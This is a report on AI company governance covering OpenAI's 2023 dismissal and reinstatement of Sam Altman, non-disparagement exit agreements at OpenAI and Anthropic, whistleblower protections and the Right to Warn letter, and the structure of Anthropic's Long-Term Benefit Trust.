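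Those four had several reasons to doubt what Altman told them. In the winter of 2022, he said that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Toner said she and her colleagues learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

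Some of these omissions may have been innocent. OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become famous, so its managers may not have thought the release worth discussing with the board. The claim about the GPT-4 approvals is more serious because the directors had to rely on the chief executive to know whether the company was following its own safety process, and by this account he gave them wrong information.

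Relations worsened in October 2023, when Toner and two co-authors published a study of how governments and companies can signal their intentions credibly. They contrasted ChatGPT's release, which they thought had pushed rivals to cut corners, with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. Altman complained that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight and could hurt OpenAI while a federal regulator was investigating it. Toner says he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with his view told the New Yorker that he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

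The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted, thought the paper was only a pretext for removing Toner. If she had left, three votes out of five would have controlled the board, and Altman and Brockman already had two. With one ally they could have appointed a new director who agreed with them, and then more. The arithmetic is right and explains why the four directors might have felt they had to act quickly. But it doesn't establish Altman's motive, and he and Brockman would first have needed two other directors to vote Toner out.

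Sutskever had meanwhile assembled about seventy pages of internal messages and other documents. He was afraid of how Altman might react, so he sent them to the other directors as disappearing messages. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

### Five days in November

The four voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November 2023. At noon the next day, Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had kept it from doing its job properly. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but asked him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI some $10 billion in cash and computing credits that year, had almost no warning.

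On Saturday an internal memo told staff that the decision to remove Altman "was not made in response to malfeasance", but it did not give the reason. Altman was at home in San Francisco with advisers in what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to a New Yorker investigation that thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #16*. Investors were pressing for his return, and the directors were already discussing it. In one tense call, the directors asked him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he didn't recall the exchange.

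Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire him, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but Amodei turned the idea down. Sutskever confirmed those talks under oath in 2026, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

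By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Staff then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. It said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed. Murati, who had raised concerns about Altman with directors, was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had dismissed Altman, also signed and apologised in public.

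Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman came back with him, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

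### Why a valid decision did not hold

The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and nobody showed that their vote was unlawful, but they controlled very little that OpenAI needed to keep working. Its engineers could leave at any time, and California law voids nearly all contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Its models ran on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's existing technology, so employees who moved there could have resumed similar work within months. If they had left, the charity would have kept its mission and legal powers but had hardly any staff.

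The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Staff had reasons besides money to sign the letter. Many admired Altman, and probably few apart from Murati and Sutskever had seen the evidence against him. Signing also carried little risk once Microsoft's offer was public, because signatories would have a job at either company. Anyone who refused might be left with worthless shares in a nearly empty company, and each new signature made this more likely. Toner has said that many employees also feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The letter shows that nearly everyone preferred his return to the collapse of the company, but not that 97% had examined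 the board's complaint and rejected it.

The directors barely explained themselves, though a fuller explanation could have given staff a reason to hesitate. Murati pressed them for one because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Shear asked for the reason when he took the job and then wrote that it was not "any specific disagreement on safety". This is compatible with the episode over the GPT-4 approvals, because the directors had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them about safety decisions and had not objected to a particular one.

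Toner told the Wall Street Journal that December that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI. Fortune (2023) summarised her account of what she called an "intimidation tactic" by the company to get her to restore Altman. She said that a company lawyer had argued that the directors would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart, and that she had replied that the mission came first. She was probably right about a charity director's legal duty. But it is hard to see how the mission would have gained if the staff had moved to Microsoft and continued the same research at a company with no such board.

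### Whether the directors judged badly

Many people who accept that the directors had cause to distrust Altman still think they handled his removal badly. The directors did not line up a successor who supported the decision, prepare Microsoft for it, or give Altman a written list of complaints to answer. They could have hired outside lawyers to investigate first, filled the empty board seats with experienced people, or required Altman to report safety decisions to the board in writing. Sutskever supported part of this criticism in an October 2025 deposition, where he called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and admitted that he had relied on Murati for some claims he had not checked with the people involved.

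In the directors' defence, a slow and open process might have failed sooner, because Altman could have used the warning to rally staff and investors or to change the board's membership. His actions in the days after his dismissal suggest that this fear was realistic.

That argument justifies secrecy before noon on Friday, but it doesn't explain the silence afterwards. By then Altman knew enough to fight back, and only the staff were still uninformed. One likely reason is that the directors wanted to protect their sources. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and was now running the company, so they could hardly publish it without exposing her. If so, they should have decided before the vote what they could say publicly and who would confirm it. An edited account of the GPT-4 approvals, for example, might have given staff something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

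The board's decision to remove Altman might still have been reversed even if the board had prepared better. A clear explanation might have persuaded some employees, but Microsoft's offer and the share sale would still have been there. An observer quoted in WIRED's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* thought that if the board had been powerless all along, it was probably good to expose that.

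### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the former directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

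The finding that nothing compelled the board to dismiss Altman is compatible with the view that the directors were right to do so, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. OpenAI nevertheless announced its full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board along with three new directors.

WilmerHale produced no written report for the public or the staff. According to the New Yorker, Altman said the new directors received oral briefings, and someone involved disputed this. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back. They had a strong reason to avoid a finding that would reopen the crisis, though this doesn't make them biased, and both had reputations to protect. Without a report, nobody outside can check how they weighed the evidence.

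### What the participants said later

Toner and McCauley gave their fullest joint account of Altman's removal in The Economist in May 2024. According to BGR, they stood by the decision and wrote that senior leaders had come to them with "grave concerns", including a belief that Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

Two years later they repeated this under oath. Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and his lawyers used Altman's dismissal to attack his honesty. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight, and said there was "no one single cause", according to Global News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies in trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reported that she and McCauley said he had told them a new model had cleared its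 safety review when it had not.

Murati described a similar incident, in which Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether that was true, she said no. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that her criticism was mostly about management. She apparently considered his conduct a serious problem but thought removing him was worse.

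Sutskever said he had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman. He stood by his concerns but said he had backed Altman's return because he didn't want OpenAI destroyed. He also disclosed a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The stake gave him a financial reason to change sides in 2023, although it had not stopped him from voting to dismiss Altman. It also makes his testimony more credible, since a shareholder gains nothing by calling the chief executive a liar. However, he and Murati both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI.

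Altman denied the charge. He blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He doubted that a lack of candour was the directors' full reason for removing him, since "they asked me to come back the next morning", as the Daily Journal reported. He also testified that his removal was an "incredible betrayal", according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). If the directors did ask him back that soon, it casts more doubt on their resolve than on their reasons, because by Saturday they could already see the company collapsing.

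David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified about what a charity's board should accept. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was necessary. Schizer answered that a board could not tolerate this even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning is sound, because a chief executive who misreports one harmless release may do the same with a dangerous one, but he was judging assumed facts. The jury that rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 was never asked whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

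Toner and McCauley argued from their experience in 2024 that a company cannot reliably govern itself under the pressure of profit and that governments have to regulate it, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported. Toner later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that companies should disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and that independent auditors should check whether they do what they claim. Such auditors could have told OpenAI's directors how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had approved, so that nobody had to rely on Altman's word, but they could not have kept the engineers from leaving.

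## 2020 to 2024: Dismissals, exit agreements and the demand for a right to warn

OpenAI's directors learned much of what they knew about Altman from people who worked for him. Employees often notice a problem first, but their employer controls their pay and can dismiss them. Between 2020 and 2024, Google and OpenAI dismissed researchers who had criticised them, though both companies gave other reasons. It also emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked departing staff to sign contracts that forbade criticism.

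### Google's ethics researchers

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team studying AI ethics. In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They argued that these models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from more web text than anyone can check. They also warned that fluent answers can fool readers into thinking a model understands what it writes. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

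That November, Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked who had reviewed it and what their objections were, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticising how Google treated women and minority staff. On 2 December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her email to the list were not what it expected of a manager. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her. She had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, so it was Google that decided to end her job that day.

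Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline instead of the usual two weeks. He also said it left out newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

Dean had a point about energy. The paper cited an outside estimate of the carbon emissions from developing one language model, and in 2021 he and other Google engineers calculated that this estimate was almost 90 times too high. That was a reason to ask for a correction or publish a reply, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted the whole paper withdrawn, since the sections on prejudice and misleading fluency didn't depend on the figure.

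More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, and promised a review. Mitchell searched her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. A company can reasonably forbid that, but an employee who suspects mistreatment may have no other way to keep the evidence, and Google alone decided whether she had gone too far.

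On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced clearer rules for reviewing papers and new procedures for sensitive departures, and said it would tie senior managers' performance reviews to diversity goals. It did not publish the findings of its review. The changes made the process more predictable, but managers still had the final say over whether researchers could publish work that criticised Google's products.

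### The agreement that OpenAI's leavers signed

Unlike Gebru and Mitchell, most people who left OpenAI could not describe in public what had happened to them. Few outsiders knew why until May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of its profits. Employees could sell these only when the company arranged a sale. The agreement worked as follows:

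1. The papers that new employees signed required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or lose even their vested units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past events, so few people worried about it.
2. When they left, they received a much longer contract, which banned them for life from disparaging OpenAI. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days.
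3. The contract required them to keep its terms secret "now and forever", according to extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. They could not even admit that they had promised to stay silent.
4. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer as a result.
5. The company could also exclude a former employee from future share sales. When one man hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he would not be able to sell them.

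Lena, a hypothetical employee, leaves OpenAI with vested units worth $2 million and wants to write about a safety test that she thinks the company rushed. If she refuses to sign the exit agreement, she sees a 20% chance that OpenAI will cancel her units, a 50% chance that it will bar her from selling them for years, which would halve their value to her, and a 30% chance that nothing will happen. Her expected loss is 20% of $2 million plus 50% of $1 million, or $900,000, which is three years' pay if her salary was $300,000. Most of the benefit of her speaking freely would go to other people.

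Even if Lena were sure OpenAI would never cancel her units, the risk of exclusion from sales would still cost her $500,000. If the company's value tripled, as it did during 2023, all of these figures would triple too. The threat therefore became stronger as OpenAI grew richer and its models more powerful.

A court might not have enforced the agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. One former employee, who later worked at the model-testing organisation METR, received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But Lena would have had to risk $2 million, and perhaps spend years in court, to find out.

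The secrecy clause also misled outsiders, who could take former employees' silence as a sign that they were satisfied. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and listed former staff who now held senior posts at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. It suggested that anyone free of the agreement should say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. The agreement was also in use in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors were struggling to justify Altman's dismissal, so former employees who could have publicly supported the directors' account had a strong financial reason not to.

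People also kept quiet for reasons other than the agreement. The METR employee said the possible financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They thought ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, as did the fear that a company would become less willing to collaborate or would make life harder for former colleagues.

### Who signed the documents

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him units worth roughly $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to disclose what he had given up.

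After Piper's first article, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a new policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Altman apologised, writing that the provision should never have been in the documents and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

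Four days later, Vox published documents that made these statements harder to believe. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign the release to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement, in one case as late as 29 April 2024. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's equity. Those papers contained the 60-day rule and gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed. They also let OpenAI choose who could take part in share sales.

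Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman had known about the provisions. The documents prove only that he signed papers containing them, and chief executives often sign long legal documents they haven't read. OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge. Either Altman read them and his apology was false, or he approved a power to take millions of dollars from critics without noticing it, and the lawyers and managers who used it for years never made him aware of it.

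On 23 May OpenAI told former employees, in a memo that CNBC saw, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. It said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

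Some of the release emails freed people from the ban on criticism, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One man who had worked there in 2017 could now criticise the company but still couldn't disclose that he had promised not to, so he wrote back to ask for permission. The memo also did not change OpenAI's control of share sales. In June, after more criticism, the company agreed to let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones.

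OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first article, after the provision had been in place for about five years. It had probably never carried out its threat, as Altman said, but it had little need to while nearly everyone signed.

### Two resignations and a dismissal

Piper's reporting began with a question about Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had just resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both announced their departures on 14 May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but three days later he said that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

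OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. Fortune reported that the company never delivered that share. OpenAI had chosen the figure itself, but it gave no public account of how much the team received. It closed the team within days of the resignations and moved some of its members to other groups. A company may have good reasons to spread safety researchers among its product teams. Altman said Leike was right that there was much more to do, and he and Brockman defended the company's record of raising awareness of AI's risks.

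OpenAI had already dismissed another member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, the leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to its mention of planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner believes the real reason for his dismissal was a memo in which he warned that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology. He sent it to some directors after a security incident, and says a personnel officer later told him it was why the company dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

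Both sides could be partly right, since a manager who is already annoyed with an employee may punish a minor breach that he would overlook in someone else. An investigator could test this by checking how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar documents, but only the company has those records. Aschenbrenner's warning reached the board, which had the power to act on it, but his managers could still dismiss him, and any colleague who believed his account had a reason not to take concerns to the board.

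### The letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that developers know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, they argued, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

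1. Make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, provided that employees protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

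Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones were anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company who gave his name. Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important, and that employees could already use an anonymous hotline.

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff publish confidential material on their own judgment, which could be dangerous. Managers who feared publication might also stop telling safety staff about problems, leaving the company more insulated than before.

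The signatories had anticipated part of this. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential details unnecessarily, and that employees should first try a company's anonymous process if it had an adequate one. But they didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee who loses an argument may sincerely believe that the process failed, while her managers believe it worked. An independent organisation could settle such disputes. Without one, the company and the employee would each judge their own case, which makes the second principle more important than it looks.

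Jacob Hilton, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed, gave the company credit for ending its ban on criticism. But he said people who disclosed information might still worry that the company would fire and sue them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

On 1 July 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, to ask for an investigation. They had already filed a formal complaint. They said that OpenAI's agreements could have exposed staff to penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). The agreements also allegedly made employees give up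 their right to government rewards for whistleblowers. Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs* reported that the whistleblowers wanted a fine for every improper agreement.

A federal rule forbids companies, including private ones, from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower rewards. The complaint therefore had a sound legal basis if OpenAI's agreements contained a similar term. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

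The SEC exists to protect investors, so it can punish a company for silencing witnesses but can't decide whether a model is safe to release. Senator Charles Grassley, to whom whistleblowers had given the letter, also asked about safety. On 1 August he wrote to Altman about press reports that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests to launch GPT-4o on time (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Grassley asked for copies of the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. Any such requests would show that employees didn't feel free to talk to regulators without OpenAI's permission.

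### Anthropic's own agreements

In late June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied for the company on LessWrong in early July (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He said that Anthropic had never linked such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission and that it had been removing the terms since 1 June.

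McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka replied that the ones he knew of had clearly forbidden it. Nanda, who had once worked at Anthropic, then disclosed that he had signed one of these confidential agreements, so he had still been bound by it when he signed the Right to Warn letter a month earlier. McCandlish responded that the company was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Anthropic released Nanda from his agreement entirely.

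The difference in money matters because severance is usually a few weeks' or months' pay that the employee hasn't yet earned, so someone who wants to speak can turn it down without losing her savings. Many companies' template contracts contain both clauses, and Anthropic may have adopted them without much thought. But its secrecy clause misled outsiders in the same way as OpenAI's. Anthropic told the public about the problem only after Habryka's post, though by McCandlish's account it had begun to fix it a month earlier.

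### What the companies adopted

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up most of their power to forbid criticism, which met much of the letter's first principle. Both also set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, though in 2024 neither sent every safety complaint to someone independent of the company.

Anthropic staff could use an outside company's website to anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The reports went to the officer in charge of the policy, who was McCandlish at the time. Anyone who distrusted him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. When people on LessWrong pointed this out, an Anthropic employee said he would suggest adding another director.

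OpenAI (2026) says it opened its anonymous hotline in April 2024, a month before the scandal. That October, OpenAI (2024) became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. In the policy, the company promised to investigate misconduct, but it referred complaints about launches and other business decisions to "the appropriate teams who have responsibility" for the matter. The people who had planned a launch might therefore review an employee's complaint that it was unsafe.

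OpenAI improved on this with a revised policy in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Safety concerns now go to the compliance team, which consults experts. The team can refer a concern to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or close the case if it decides that the right people have already considered the matter. The policy allows employees to contact any government authority without telling OpenAI first, but it classes unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct.

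AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy. It found that the new one at least partly met eight of them, though OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received them. The policy still offers no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee, and AIWI couldn't tell how independent the compliance team is. AIWI advised people with serious concerns to see a lawyer before they report internally, citing research that over 90% of those who allege retaliation under federal whistleblower laws had reported inside their companies. But if most whistleblowers go to their employer first, most of those who allege retaliation will have done so too, so the figure alone doesn't show that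 reporting internally is riskier.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. The policies may have been good, but applicants and outside experts could not check. New laws, such as California's 2025 act on frontier AI, have made some protections compulsory.

None of the five companies publicly adopted the fourth principle, but European law comes close to it. According to an appendix to OpenAI's 2026 policy, staff in the European Union may be protected if they go public after a company or an authority has failed to act in time. The same applies if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that an authority would expose them to retaliation. If an employee and the company disagree about whether these conditions were met, a European court can decide.

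## 2023 to 2026: Anthropic's trust and the promise to pause that it withdrew

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they wanted a company whose commitment to safety would survive commercial pressure. On 19 September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Anthropic announced two arrangements meant to protect that commitment. An independent trust would gradually gain the right to elect most of the company's directors, and a published policy would oblige Anthropic to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The trust has since gained its majority, though the founders can block one of the four appointments it needs for that majority. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause.

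### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Together they hold one Class T share. They can't sell it and it earns them nothing, but it lets them elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three. Each increase depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised.

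The trustees elected Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. In February 2026 they added Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term. In April the trustees elected Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and their appointees became a majority of the seven-member board. Kreps had left by October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed one of the four board seats filled by the trust as vacant.

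Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chaired the trust in October 2026. More recent appointees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of America's central bank, who joined in July 2026.

One of the original trustees, Paul Christiano, was a leading researcher on AI alignment, but he left in April 2024 for a government post. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The appointments since Christiano left support this view. A former central banker may be good at noticing when executives are evasive, but he would need help to judge whether a safety test was sound.

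Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and gave up his seat later that year to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But his move also raised a question about independence, because trustees who might want to work at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A compulsory waiting period before trustees could take jobs there would weaken that reason.

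The trustees also need information. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said it must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. That would cover a merger more clearly than a worrying test result. To learn the results of safety tests, the trustees depend largely on what managers and directors choose to tell them, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

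### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). To prepare for this, it divided its shares into five classes, as set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

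| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost none |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This spreads power more widely than at Meta or SpaceX. In a draft described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, objected that founder control leaves shareholder activists no way to hold the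 company to account, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. The founders could reply that investors who want faster growth would use that voting power to oppose a delay for safety.

The listing documents also showed that the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. The trustees elect three directors, and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies like Anthropic in which one holder controls the election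 of the board.

Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei is about to release a dangerous model. They can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, so they need four directors to vote against him. They can replace their three directors with people who will. If the three directors whom the founders chose support him, the seventh director decides, and the trustees can't replace that person unless the committee agrees. While the seventh seat is empty, the vote may be tied, and under the rules in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie.

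The trust's power should grow if enough founders leave. Their Class F share will then disappear, and the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. This would slow a hostile takeover, because a buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the board.

### Who can abolish the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic didn't say how large it was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. Anthropic defended the override as a safeguard, because the trust was an experiment and its design might have flaws.

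The agreement that governs the trust was still secret in October 2026, and a Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque. The listing did make the conditions for abolishing the trust clearer. NPR reported that all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must agree.

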